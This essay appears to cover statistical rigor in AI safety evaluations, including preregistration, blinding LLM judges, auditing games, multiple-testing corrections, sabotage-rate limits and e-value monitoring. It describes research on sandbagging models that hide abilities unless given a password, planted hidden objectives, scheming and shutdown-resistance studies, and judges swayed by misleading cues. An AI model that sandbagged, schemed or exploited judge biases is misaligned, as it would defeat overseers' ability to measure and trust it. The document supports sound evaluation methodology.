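These choices can change results a lot. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), making a judge's instructions lenient instead of strict changed between 32% and 70.5% of its verdicts, depending on which model was the judge. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds. One scaffold, which splits a question into parts and has the model answer them separately, made Claude Opus 4.6 do 17 percentage points worse on a test of flattery and Llama 4 do 19 points better. Detecting refusals with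 a keyword search instead of a language-model judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five secondary findings. But the main finding, that this scaffold lowered the average safety score, held under all 18 combinations of choices in the primary check.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimate toward it, as it does with people. Depending on the version, the effect was strong, absent or reversed. An evaluator who can choose among checkpoints has similar freedom over the result. If five checkpoints each commit an average of ten acts of sabotage per million tasks, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them commits none in 100,000 tasks.

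### Freezing the rules

The developer can tune its analysis on data that won't count toward the result, as physicists do. It sets some tasks aside as a development set, uses them to settle the definition, the judge's prompt and the exclusion rules, and then freezes all three. It opens the remaining tasks, the sealed set, only once. If it also publishes the plan before collecting the data, it has preregistered the analysis, as is common in medicine and psychology.

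Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, urged their field to copy particle physics. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses before an experiment and to estimate the systematic uncertainty that comes from choices such as the dataset and the training settings. They suspected that, without such estimates, many papers claiming record performance had no statistical power to detect the improvement they reported. They also supported a workshop that would accept papers before anyone knew the results. Seven years later, Gringras still describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

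Two papers from 2026 are exceptions. For *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of what language models say about themselves, researchers wrote down 13 predictions after working with the development data, then scored the test data only once. Nine predictions held as written. *IatroBench*, a preregistered test of what models leave out of medical answers, includes a table of departures from the plan. These include using pilot data that the researchers had promised to exclude and skipping a planned check of one scoring method against physicians' ratings.

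Gringras also departed from a registered plan, replacing the questions meant to test flattery after realizing that they didn't measure a safety property. Preregistration can't prevent such changes and probably shouldn't, but it lets readers see them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting evaluations, includes an item on whether evaluators publicly registered their design before building the test.

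Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template that covers the exact model version, the full prompts, the judge's instructions and the rules for excluding answers. Researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, since they could otherwise try many and register only the version that worked. Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that such cheap, fast experiments make it easy to search for a version that works. That seems right, but the template still depends on researchers to report their earlier trials honestly.

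*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stronger safeguard. The researchers registered their protocol on March 25, 2026, and applied it to models released later, so they couldn't have tried the analysis on those models before registering. A developer could likewise register its rules before it finishes training the checkpoint it will test.

### What the judge shouldn't know

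A judge needs the definition of sabotage and the full record of the task, but not information about who made the model, what anyone expects to find or what will happen after the verdict.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave language-model judges tools for checking an agent's work, such as running code or querying a database. They then added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges had gotten right without it. In these cases, the two Claude judges had usually checked the evidence and reached the correct conclusion before deferring to the note. Even a remark from somebody who admitted to only skimming the record reversed about one correct verdict in ten. Simple remedies reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

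The developer's reviewers get a similar cue. They read only flagged transcripts, so they know what the first judge concluded. Mixing in unflagged transcripts and removing the labels would hide that judge's conclusion.

Knowing the consequences of a verdict can also sway a judge. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) showed three judges the same answers with and without a sentence about the consequences of the scores. In the largest shift in the experiment, one judge flagged 33.1% of borderline harmful answers as unsafe without the sentence, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would earn the model release to millions of users. A keyword search found no mention of these consequences in the judge's written reasoning, so reading it probably wouldn't have revealed the bias. For openly harmful answers to the same benchmark's requests, the changes ranged from a drop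 of 5 points to a rise of 3.

Labels that identify the source have smaller but consistent effects. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate selections of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher than those labeled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Without labels, the judges' apparent preference for their own work largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for quality and each judge's strictness. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that even a filename can shift a judge's score. It suggests scrambling such information before judging, but a model's writing style is harder to hide.

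The examples in a judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. Ahmad (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found that examples skewed toward acceptance raised a judge's acceptance rate by 20 to 30 percentage points on questions about videos, but examples skewed toward rejection did not lower it by a similar amount.

None of these experiments measured how well judges recognize rare sabotage, so the size of the bias there is unknown. But removing names and expectations takes almost no effort. Gringras removed signs of the model and the scaffold from the answers that a language model judged, about a fifth of the total. The rest were multiple-choice, and a program checked them against a key.

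### Auditing games

The closest equivalent in AI to LIGO's secretly planted signal is the auditing game, in which one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, teams searched a model for an objective that colleagues had planted, without knowing what it was. But the game included no models without a planted objective, so it couldn't show how often auditors would report one that wasn't there.

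In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included decoys among the models to be tested. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, and a referee enforced the rules.

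The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It was over 90% confident that each harmless model was sandbagging, and the only model it recommended for release was a sandbagger. In a second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer revealed the sandbagger it had missed, but the team also lost confidence in the one it had correctly identified earlier, and it finished with two of the five models classified correctly.

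The first score shows that a competent team can be confidently wrong, but not that the methods were worse than guessing, since somebody flipping coins would get at most one out of five right 19% of the time. Some other techniques the researchers tried after the game looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that success after learning the answers is weak evidence that the team could have won.

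In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behavior, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue.

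Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, and at least some of the published counts include those 12, so the test set was not fully held out. The agent also knew that every model had something to find. *AuditBench* therefore measures a kind of detection efficiency but not the rate of false accusations.

Like LIGO's physicists, Taylor's blue team couldn't tell in advance which cases were real, but it knew the whole exercise was a game. A developer could get closer to real conditions by secretly mixing transcripts of staged sabotage into its own test, as dark matter experiments do with fake events.

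As in physics, the planted flaws have to be believable. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on one group of models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. An auditor's measured efficiency therefore depends heavily on how colleagues planted the flaw, and nobody knows which method best imitates a flaw that arises by accident.

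### The criticism of scheming evaluations

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the strongest criticism of researchers who look for striking failures. It compares studies of scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing goals people don't want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes until one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

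Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in the scheming literature: reliance on anecdotes, missing hypotheses and control conditions, weak theory, and exaggerated interpretation. For example, one study of cheating at chess defined a "hack" so broadly that it could include a merely unexpected move. Other studies tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs, then tell it to shut down, and treat inconsistent compliance as resistance. A control could give equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the model complied just as inconsistently, the shutdown scenario would not explain the behavior.

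Summerfield and colleagues attribute part of the problem to motivated reasoning. Most of these papers come from a small, close-knit community that is sincerely worried about AI, which may make its members too quick to see bad intentions. They recommend control conditions, counts alongside anecdotes, and possibly preregistration and joint studies by researchers who disagree.

Some researchers thought the criticism was too broad. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that he felt "lumped in" with weaker work, although Summerfield and colleagues had praised the control condition in his study. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the criticism as evidence that such tests exist to grab headlines. People who would rather not regulate AI also have an interest in how others interpret this evidence.

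The complaint about anecdotes is strongest when a paper claims a frequency, because selected transcripts can't give a rate. Summerfield and colleagues also consider the objection that researchers should accept weak evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. They answer that researchers should assess the evidence without regard to the stakes. This needn't delay precautions, because a developer can estimate the rate neutrally and still decide that a small chance of disaster justifies waiting.

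### A protocol for the developer

Blinding creates two problems that matter more here than in physics. First, someone has to read transcripts to discover failures nobody thought to define and to find broken scoring. Gringras read answers next to their scores and found a programming error that had created a false 48-point gap. Second, a severe finding needs a response before the analysis is finished. A particle signal in a detector, real or fake, harms nobody while physicists finish their work, but an agent that has learned to sabotage its tasks may already be working on the developer's own computers.

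The following protocol tries to limit both costs.

1. Before training ends, the developer publishes its definition of sabotage, the unit of use and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. It draws 10,000 of its 100,000 tasks at random as a development set, and an outside evaluator keeps the other 90,000.
2. Analysts run the development tasks, read as many transcripts as they like and settle the scaffold, the judge's prompt and threshold, and the exclusion rules. A rule might exclude every task in which a tool crashed, whatever the model did. They publish the final version and freeze it.
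3. The evaluator runs the sealed tasks and secretly adds 50 transcripts of staged sabotage.
4. The judge screens everything. Two reviewers then read the flagged transcripts mixed with 100 unflagged ones, without names, flags or any hint of the expected count.
5. Anyone who sees evidence of serious harm alerts a safety officer outside the analysis at once. The officer checks whether the transcript is staged and, if it isn't, can stop the test or the release.
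6. The evaluator removes the staged transcripts, and the analysts calculate the limits once, by the published rules.
7. Everybody may then read everything. If they find a scoring error, they publish the result with and without the correction.

Setting aside the development tasks raises the upper limit on the sabotage rate only slightly. If the process finds 30 of the 50 staged cases, its recall is about 60%, give or take 7 percentage points. If it then finds no real sabotage in the sealed set, the 90% limit is 43 acts per million tasks, compared with 38 if all 100,000 tasks had counted. The staged cases also keep reviewers from knowing which transcripts will affect the result. This partly answers Klein and Roodman's doubt about blinding people who inspect events one at a time.

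The development set will miss most of the rare, unexpected kinds of failure. One that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 63% chance of appearing in it, but one that occurs once in 100,000 has only a 10% chance, so the free reading in the last step is important. If that reading reveals a new kind of failure, the developer should report it immediately as an unplanned finding, then define it and measure its rate on new tasks. Vaccaro gives the same answer to the worry that preregistration would prevent chance discoveries.

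An alarm may end the blinding early, but that is a minor loss if the danger is real. The sabotage still counts against the tested checkpoint, even if the developer fixes the cause the same day. The repaired model is a different checkpoint and needs its own sealed set. The outside evaluator should keep a public record of every sealed set it opens. Otherwise, the developer could keep repairing and retesting, then publish only the test the model passed.

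## What changes when many searches are run, or one search is repeated?

A developer that fixes the rules of every test in advance can still mislead itself by running many tests. Some will give striking results by chance, so a result is weaker evidence if it was the best or worst of a hundred.

### Local and global p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one when there is nothing to find. When the developer's judge raised eight flags against three expected false alarms, the p-value was 1.2%. Suppose the developer ran the same kind of test for 20 different behaviors, and one of them gave those eight flags. If the model is harmless and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one of them gives eight or more flags is

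$$1-(1-0.012)^{20}\approx 21\%$$

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reviews how physicists handle this problem. The 1.2% is the local p-value, calculated for one test alone, and the 21% is the global p-value, calculated for all 20 tests together. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one, or about 18 here.

Physicists usually convert p-values into standard deviations of a normal distribution, written σ. A 3σ excess has a probability of 1 in 740, a 4σ excess 1 in 32,000 and a 5σ excess 1 in 3.5 million.

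### Where 5σ comes from

In the 1960s, physicists looked for new particles by plotting histograms of the combined masses of fragments from collisions and searching them for bumps. Many bumps disappeared when the experiment was repeated. Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, estimated how many bumps chance alone would produce. American laboratories had measured about 1.4 million collisions in a year, and he guessed that the rest of the world had measured half that number. The fragments could be combined in about 35 million ways. A typical histogram contained about 2,500 combinations, so physicists were drawing some 15,000 histograms a year. Rosenfeld assumed that each could produce ten misleading bumps, which made 150,000 opportunities a year for a fluctuation to look like a particle.

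That many opportunities should produce about two hundred 3σ bumps and four or five 4σ bumps a year by chance. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5σ, and told experimenters that anything smaller was only a reason to repeat the experiment. Chance would produce a 5σ bump about once in 23 years.

His colleague Gerry Lynch had written a program called GAME to show physicists how easily they could fool themselves. The user drew a smooth curve through a colleague's data, and the program simulated 100 histograms from the curve and hid the real one among them. People asked to pick the most surprising histogram often chose a fake. Grosso and colleagues retell an account of its first use, in which the experimenter judged two of the fakes significant and dismissed the rest, including his own real one.

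Physicists still require 5σ for a discovery, but they usually apply it to the local p-value. Grosso and colleagues propose applying it to the global p-value. In Rosenfeld's day nobody could calculate the trial factor of a particular search, so the threshold had to include a margin for it. Now that physicists can calculate it, the margin only needs to cover what they still can't, such as the effect of all the other searches.

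### Estimating the trial factor

A physicist looking for a particle of unknown mass tests a continuous range of masses. Neighboring masses share most of their data, so the number of independent tests isn't obvious. She could simulate the whole search assuming the particle doesn't exist, and count how often a bump at least as large as the one she observed appears anywhere in the range. For a 5σ bump, this would take about ten million simulations.

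Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a shortcut that takes about 100.

1. At every possible mass, the physicist calculates how strongly the data favor a particle there. This gives a jagged curve whose height is the square of the local significance.
2. She simulates 100 experiments that contain only background, and counts how often each curve rises through a low level. Gross and Vitells used a level of 0.5 and found an average of 4.34 crossings per experiment.
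3. She extrapolates to the height of the real bump. The statistician Robert Davies had shown that the expected number of crossings falls with the height $c$ in proportion to $e^{-c/2}$.

A 5σ bump has a height of 25, so the expected number of crossings is $4.34\times e^{-(25-0.5)/2}$, or about 2 in 100,000. Because this number is so small, it is nearly the same as the probability of at least one such bump. The trial factor follows from a simple approximation:

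$$\text{trial factor}\approx 1+\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\mathcal N\,Z$$

Here $Z$ is the local significance and $\mathcal N$ is the effective number of independent regions in the search range, 5.58 in this example. The trial factor is therefore about 22 for a 3σ bump and 36 for a 5σ bump, which reduces a local 5σ to a global 4.3σ. The factor grows with significance because the mass of a stronger signal can be measured more precisely, so more possible masses can be distinguished within the same range. Gross and Vitells checked the method against about a million simulated experiments and found very good agreement for large bumps.

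### A bump that lasted and one that vanished

When the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider announced the Higgs boson in *Observation of a new particle* (2012), the excess had a local significance of 5.9σ. The search covered masses from 110 to 600 GeV (a proton has a mass of just under 1 GeV). Allowing for that range reduced the significance to 5.1σ, which corresponds to a trial factor of about 100. Allowing only for the range from 110 to 150 GeV, most of which earlier results had not ruled out, gave 5.3σ. The size of the correction depends partly on the choice of range, and reasonable physicists could choose differently.

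In 2015, ATLAS saw more pairs of photons with a combined mass of around 750 GeV than expected. *Search for resonances in diphoton events* (2016) gives the excess a local significance of 3.9σ, or about 1 chance in 20,000, but a global significance of only 2.1σ, or about 1 in 56. CMS had a 3.4σ excess at about the same mass, according to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019). Both experiments collected much more data in 2016. ATLAS found no excess near 750 GeV in the new data (*Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states*, 2017), and neither did CMS (*Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, 2016). CMS did find another excess near 620 GeV, of up to 2.7σ locally but less than 1σ globally.

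A global p-value doesn't settle whether an excess is real. ATLAS's 2011 data contained an early hint of the Higgs boson with a local significance of 2.9σ. *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012) estimates that background alone had a 15% chance of producing such an excess somewhere in the range, a global significance of about 1σ. That hint was much weaker than the one at 750 GeV but turned out to be real. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to expect a Higgs boson and none to expect a particle at 750 GeV, but they needed new data to decide both cases. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* points out that a repeat experiment that checks one specified mass needs little or no correction.

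### How far "elsewhere" extends

Grosso and colleagues distinguish three scopes. The narrowest covers all the masses in a single search. A wider one covers many analyses, such as a search by the CDF experiment near Chicago that scanned 5,036 mass distributions. The widest covers everything a laboratory does. A graduate student might find a 3σ excess in her search noteworthy, while the head of the experiment, who sees hundreds of searches, expects a few such excesses.

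Physicists can correct for the first two by simulating the whole search, including every distribution it scans. Nobody formally corrects for the third, which is one reason the 5σ threshold is so strict. Grosso and colleagues therefore ask analysts to publish the local and global p-values together and specify what they counted as "elsewhere". *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) adds that analysts should decide what counts as "elsewhere" before the analysis.

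AI evaluators face the same choice of which searches to count. If a model misbehaves in one version of a scenario, the tester who wrote it may count the 50 versions she tried. Her manager may count the thousand scenarios the whole team ran, and an outside reader may wonder how many other models the company tested. None of them can make the correction from a report that gives only the p-value for the most alarming version.

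### Ten false findings from a harmless model

Suppose the team tests each of 1,000 scenarios for more misbehavior than false alarms would explain, and reports a finding whenever the p-value is below 1%. Even if nothing is wrong with the model, the team will report ten findings on average, and the chance of reporting none is about 1 in 23,000.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each scenario then needs a p-value below 1 in 100,000, and the chance of any false finding is at most 1%, regardless of how the scenarios depend on one another. But a threshold this strict also misses many real problems.

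Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false. The analyst sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{N}\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of false findings she will tolerate. She accepts that result and all those above it on the list. The threshold becomes more lenient as the number of small p-values grows, because a list with many real findings can absorb a few false ones.

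Grosso and colleagues compared the two methods in simulated searches through 50 types of collision, ten of which contained a signal. They set $\alpha$ at 5%, so the Bonferroni method required a p-value below 0.1%. In one search, the sixth-smallest p-value was 0.35% and came from a type of collision that did contain a signal. The Bonferroni method missed the signal, but the Benjamini–Hochberg method detected it because its threshold for the sixth-smallest p-value was 0.6%. The averages over 3,000 searches were as follows.

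| Correction | Signals found, out of 10 | Searches with at least one false finding | Average share of findings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 85% | 20% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4.9 | 22% | 4% |
| Bonferroni | 3.4 | 4% | 1% |

Grosso and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate when screening for things to follow up, and using the stricter standard when announcing a discovery. A team looking for dangerous behavior is screening. Because a missed failure may reach customers and a false lead only leads to some extra testing, the team can use a lenient first threshold as long as it retests every finding on new samples. If it retests the ten false findings from the harmless model at the 1% level, 0.1 will remain on average.

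Automated searches need such checks. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied systems at Google DeepMind in which one model looks for patterns in another's behavior, such as summaries of famous novels exceeding 100 words more than 20% of the time. Without a correction, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the search method. One of the methods came from Sheshadri and colleagues, whose *AuditBench* measured how often auditors find planted behaviors but not how often they report behaviors that aren't there.

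Madras and colleagues then used half of each search's budget to test its findings with new queries, and applied a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that works even when the tests overlap. This lowered the false discovery rate to about their 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer real patterns on average. A refinement that adjusts to the number of patterns actually tested found more real patterns under the same guarantee.

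### Claiming that many behaviors are all rare

Physicists adjust a discovery's significance for the number of masses they searched, but they don't adjust upper limits. Suppose a physicist excludes a particle at each of a thousand masses, with 95% confidence each time. If the particle exists, it has only one mass. Excluding the other 999 is correct, so the only possible mistake is excluding the true mass, which has a 5% chance of happening.

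*Note on Look Elsewhere Effect in Exclusion Testing* (Lockhart, 2010) generalizes the argument to show that if at most $k$ of the tested hypotheses can be true together, the trial factor is at most $k$. For a single particle, $k=1$. Some theories predict five Higgs bosons, so a physicist could wrongly exclude up to five masses. Lockhart therefore divides the allowed error by five, which means the physicist needs about 2.6σ at each mass to keep the overall chance of a false exclusion at the 2σ level.

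An AI model has no such restriction. It can sabotage code, leak passwords and help with weapons, and each of these behaviors can occur more often than the developer claims. Suppose there are $k=20$ behaviors, and the true rate of each is exactly $3/n$, the 95% upper limit from a clean test of $n$ tasks. Each behavior has a 5% chance of not appearing in the test, so if they occur independently, the chance that at least one doesn't appear is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A developer who publishes 20 separate limits, each at 95% confidence, could therefore have a 64% chance of setting at least one too low.

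The correction is cheap, however. Dividing the 5% by the number of behaviors $m$ gives a limit, for any behavior that never appears, of

$$p_{\text{up}}=\frac{\ln(m/0.05)}{n}$$

For 20 behaviors this limit is $6/n$, twice the limit for one. With the developer's 100,000 tasks, that is 60 per million instead of 30. The limit grows with the logarithm of $m$, so even for 1,000 behaviors it is only $9.9/n$.

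The developer can avoid the correction by counting all 20 behaviors together. If the test shows none of them, the rule of three applies to the event "any of these behaviors", so their combined rate is at most $3/n$, and so is each individual rate. This doesn't contradict Lockhart's result. The developer makes the claim only if all 20 counts are zero. If one behavior has a rate above $3/n$, it will appear in the test and prevent the claim at least 95% of the time, and the other 19 can only make a false claim less likely. The correction is needed when a developer publishes whichever of the 20 separate limits come out low.

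Pooling has drawbacks when the test records any failures. One failure of any kind raises the combined limit to $4.74/n$. Two raise it to $6.30/n$, which is worse than the separate limit of $6/n$ for a behavior that never appeared. If one of the 20 behaviors is common and fairly harmless, its failures will dominate the pooled count. False alarms also accumulate. If the judge raises an average of three for each behavior, the pooled count will include 60, so pooling works best when people review the flags. The developer should choose between pooled and separate limits before it opens the sealed tasks.

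In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI preregistered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behavior would reach a rate of about 0.003%, or 30 per million, in ChatGPT's traffic. This is a joint claim about every new type, including those that nobody has named yet.

The usual 95% confidence level may also be too low for claims that an AI model is safe. Grosso and colleagues explain that physicists accept 95% for exclusions because wrongly excluding a particle does little damage, since somebody will find it later. They require 5σ for discoveries because a false one can misdirect a whole field. For an AI developer, a false claim of safety is the more serious error, because it may lead to a catastrophe, while a false finding of danger leads to some unnecessary work. With no failures in $n$ tasks, the upper limit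 on the failure rate at 5σ confidence is about $15/n$, so reaching a given limit takes only five times as many tasks as at 95%. The extra tasks protect against bad luck but don't reduce systematic uncertainty.

### Five runs and one clean result

According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, physicists' limits do need care when several experiments test the same theory. If people treat the theory as excluded when any one experiment excludes it, a true theory has several chances to be wrongly excluded. The remedy is to combine the data from all the experiments into a single limit.

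The same thing happens when a developer repeats a test. A model with a sabotage rate of $3/n$ passes one clean run of $n$ tasks 5% of the time. In five independent runs, the chance that at least one is clean is

$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%$$

If all five runs tested the same model, the developer should combine the results. At a true rate of 30 acts per million tasks, five runs of 100,000 tasks would show about 15 acts in total, which is enough to make clear that the model isn't safe. If all five runs are clean, combining them helps the developer by lowering the upper limit on the rate from 30 per million to 6.

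Runs on five different checkpoints can't be added in this way, because the rate may differ between checkpoints. A developer that releases whichever checkpoint tested clean needs a higher limit to account for having chosen among them. For five checkpoints this is about $4.6/n$, or 46 per million. The developer can also choose a checkpoint using one set of tasks and then test only that checkpoint on a new set. If the new test is clean, the limit is again $3/n$. The new test is also useful because checkpoints from one training run are usually similar, so if four of them committed sabotage, the clean result for the fifth was probably luck.

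### Retesting after a fix

When a test reveals a failure, developers try to fix it and run the same prompts again. If the failure comes back, the fix didn't work, but a clean result is much weaker evidence of success than it seems.

Suppose 50 in every million real tasks always provoke sabotage, each for a different reason. A test of 100,000 tasks will contain about five of them. The developer trains the model until it handles those five properly, then runs the same 100,000 tasks again. The other 99,995 were harmless the first time, so the second run will show no sabotage unless the training caused new problems. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 30 per million, but the true rate is still almost 50 per million. A fresh set of 100,000 tasks would produce about five new failures on average, and would produce none less than 1% of the time.

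Many failures are also partly random. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, it will pass all of ten retries 90% of the time even if the developer changed nothing. Showing that the rate on that prompt is now below 1% takes about 300 retries without a harmful answer. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a small Qwen model without a safety prompt answered each of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests five times, and 36 of the requests led to at least one failure. After 20 more answers to each request, 21 of the other 277 had also led to a failure, which brought the total to 57.

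Williams and colleagues tested how well old failures predict a new model's behavior. OpenAI keeps sets of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and the researchers used them to predict whether various kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common after a new release. Among the kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Predictions were right 92% of the time when the researchers instead took a random sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Old failures are worth keeping to check that a known problem hasn't returned, but estimating the new model's rate requires new tasks drawn from the whole range of use.

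### Checking before the test is over

A developer may also change the size of a test in response to its results. Suppose it wants to claim a rate of at most one per million and plans to stop after three million tasks without a failure. If it sees one failure, it extends the test to 4.74 million tasks, and if it sees a second, to 6.3 million. These sizes are correct for one and two failures if the developer fixes the size beforehand. But when the test is extended this way, a model with a rate of exactly one per million has a 5% chance of passing at three million tasks, a further 2.6% chance at 4.74 million and another 1.8% at 6.3 million. In total, it passes 9.4% of the time instead of 5%.

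Physicists rarely worry about checking a search repeatedly as data accumulate. Grosso and colleagues note that the highest significance someone can expect to reach this way grows only as $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, where $n$ is the amount of data. This growth is so slow that it hardly matters at 5σ, but it matters a good deal at 95% confidence, where anyone who keeps collecting data and checking will eventually cross the threshold by chance.

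Medical researchers have to check their trials early because they can't keep giving patients a harmful drug until the planned end. In a group sequential design, they plan a few early checks with stricter thresholds. With alpha-spending, they decide in advance how much of the allowed error, $\alpha$, they may use by the time they have collected a given share of the data. This lets them choose the dates of the checks later.

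The developer could split its 5% error allowance equally between an early check and a later one. To pass the early check, the model then needs 3.7 million clean tasks instead of three million. If exactly one failure has occurred by then, the developer continues to 5.0 million tasks, and the model passes if there are no more failures. A model that fails once per million tasks on average now has a 2.5% chance of passing at each check, or 5% in total.

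### Betting against a safety claim

Once a model is in use, tasks keep arriving and there is no natural last check. E-values are designed for this situation. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of somebody who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the bettor starts with \$1 and puts everything she has into each new bet. If the hypothesis is true, her expected wealth never rises above \$1, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$:

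$$P\left(\text{wealth ever reaches }1/\alpha\right)\le\alpha$$

At 5%, the threshold is \$20. The guarantee holds even if the bettor checks her wealth after every bet and stops whenever she likes. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value without a correction can produce far too many false positives, and that a Bayesian threshold isn't automatically safe either.

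Suppose the developer has released its model with the claim that it commits at most one act of sabotage per million tasks. Each day, reviewers examine a random 100,000 of the day's ten million tasks. The bettor bets that the true rate is ten per million. Every act of sabotage is then ten times as likely under her hypothesis as under the developer's, so it multiplies her wealth by ten. Every clean task is very slightly less likely, and 100,000 of them reduce her wealth to 41% of what it was. After $k$ acts in $N$ tasks, she has

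$$E=10^{k}\,e^{-9N/1{,}000{,}000}$$

| Day | Acts of sabotage found that day | Wealth at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | \$0.41 |
| 2 | 1 | \$1.65 |
| 3 | 0 | \$0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | \$2.73 |
| 5 | 2 | \$111 |

On the fifth day her wealth passes \$20 and the alarm goes off. If the developer's claim is true, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the model's whole lifetime.

The bettor's choice of ten per million doesn't affect this guarantee, but it affects how quickly she catches a false claim. If the true rate is ten per million, her wealth will typically pass \$20 within a few days. If it is three per million, the claim is still false, but she will tend to lose money because she bet on too high a rate. She can protect herself by putting 50 cents on ten per million and 50 cents on three per million. The guarantee still holds because an average of e-values is also an e-value.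 At a true rate of three per million, the second bet should bring her to \$20 in about a month.

The same method works for testing before release if the bettor bets that the rate is low instead. The hypothesis is now that the rate is at least one per million, and she bets that it is one per ten million. Her wealth grows with each task that has no failure, and she loses 90% of it with each failure. When she reaches \$20, the developer can claim a rate below one per million with 95% confidence. The table compares the number of tasks this takes with the number needed in a test whose size the developer fixes in advance.

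| Failures seen | Tasks needed, size fixed in advance | Tasks needed, free to stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 3.3 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 5.9 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |

For a good model, which will probably have no failures, being free to stop the test at any time requires about 11% more tasks. That seems worthwhile, since testers never have to explain why they stopped when they did.

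Researchers have begun to use e-values to monitor AI systems. *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) uses them to test whether a deployed model's average error has risen above a safety threshold. *E-valuator* (2025) applies them within a single agent task. After each step, another program scores the agent's work so far, and an alarm goes off when the scores look much more like those of failed tasks than of successful ones. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the exact guarantee weakens in practice because developers have to use past tasks to estimate what scores to expect from failed and successful tasks.

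The guarantee also depends on the hypothesis accurately describing the data when nothing is wrong. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that e-value alarms on real streams of forecasts went off in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested, because the data didn't meet that condition. If the judge raised ten false alarms per million tasks and nobody reviewed the flags, the bettor would grow rich and the developer's alarm would go off even if the model never committed sabotage. The paper therefore recommends running the alarm on clean data for as long as it will run in use, and publishing how often it goes off.

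## Do AI models satisfy the assumptions behind these statistics?

The limits calculated so far assume that tasks fail independently, that test tasks resemble real ones, and that the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Protons very nearly meet all three conditions. One decay doesn't set off another, protons in the tank are like protons anywhere else, and the detector doesn't affect whether they decay. AI models can violate all three, which usually means the true upper limit is higher than the calculated one.

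### Tasks that fail together

Writing 100,000 separate tasks is expensive. Suppose the developer wrote 1,000 templates instead and made 100 versions of each by changing the names, files and figures. Tasks from the same template would tend to succeed or fail together.

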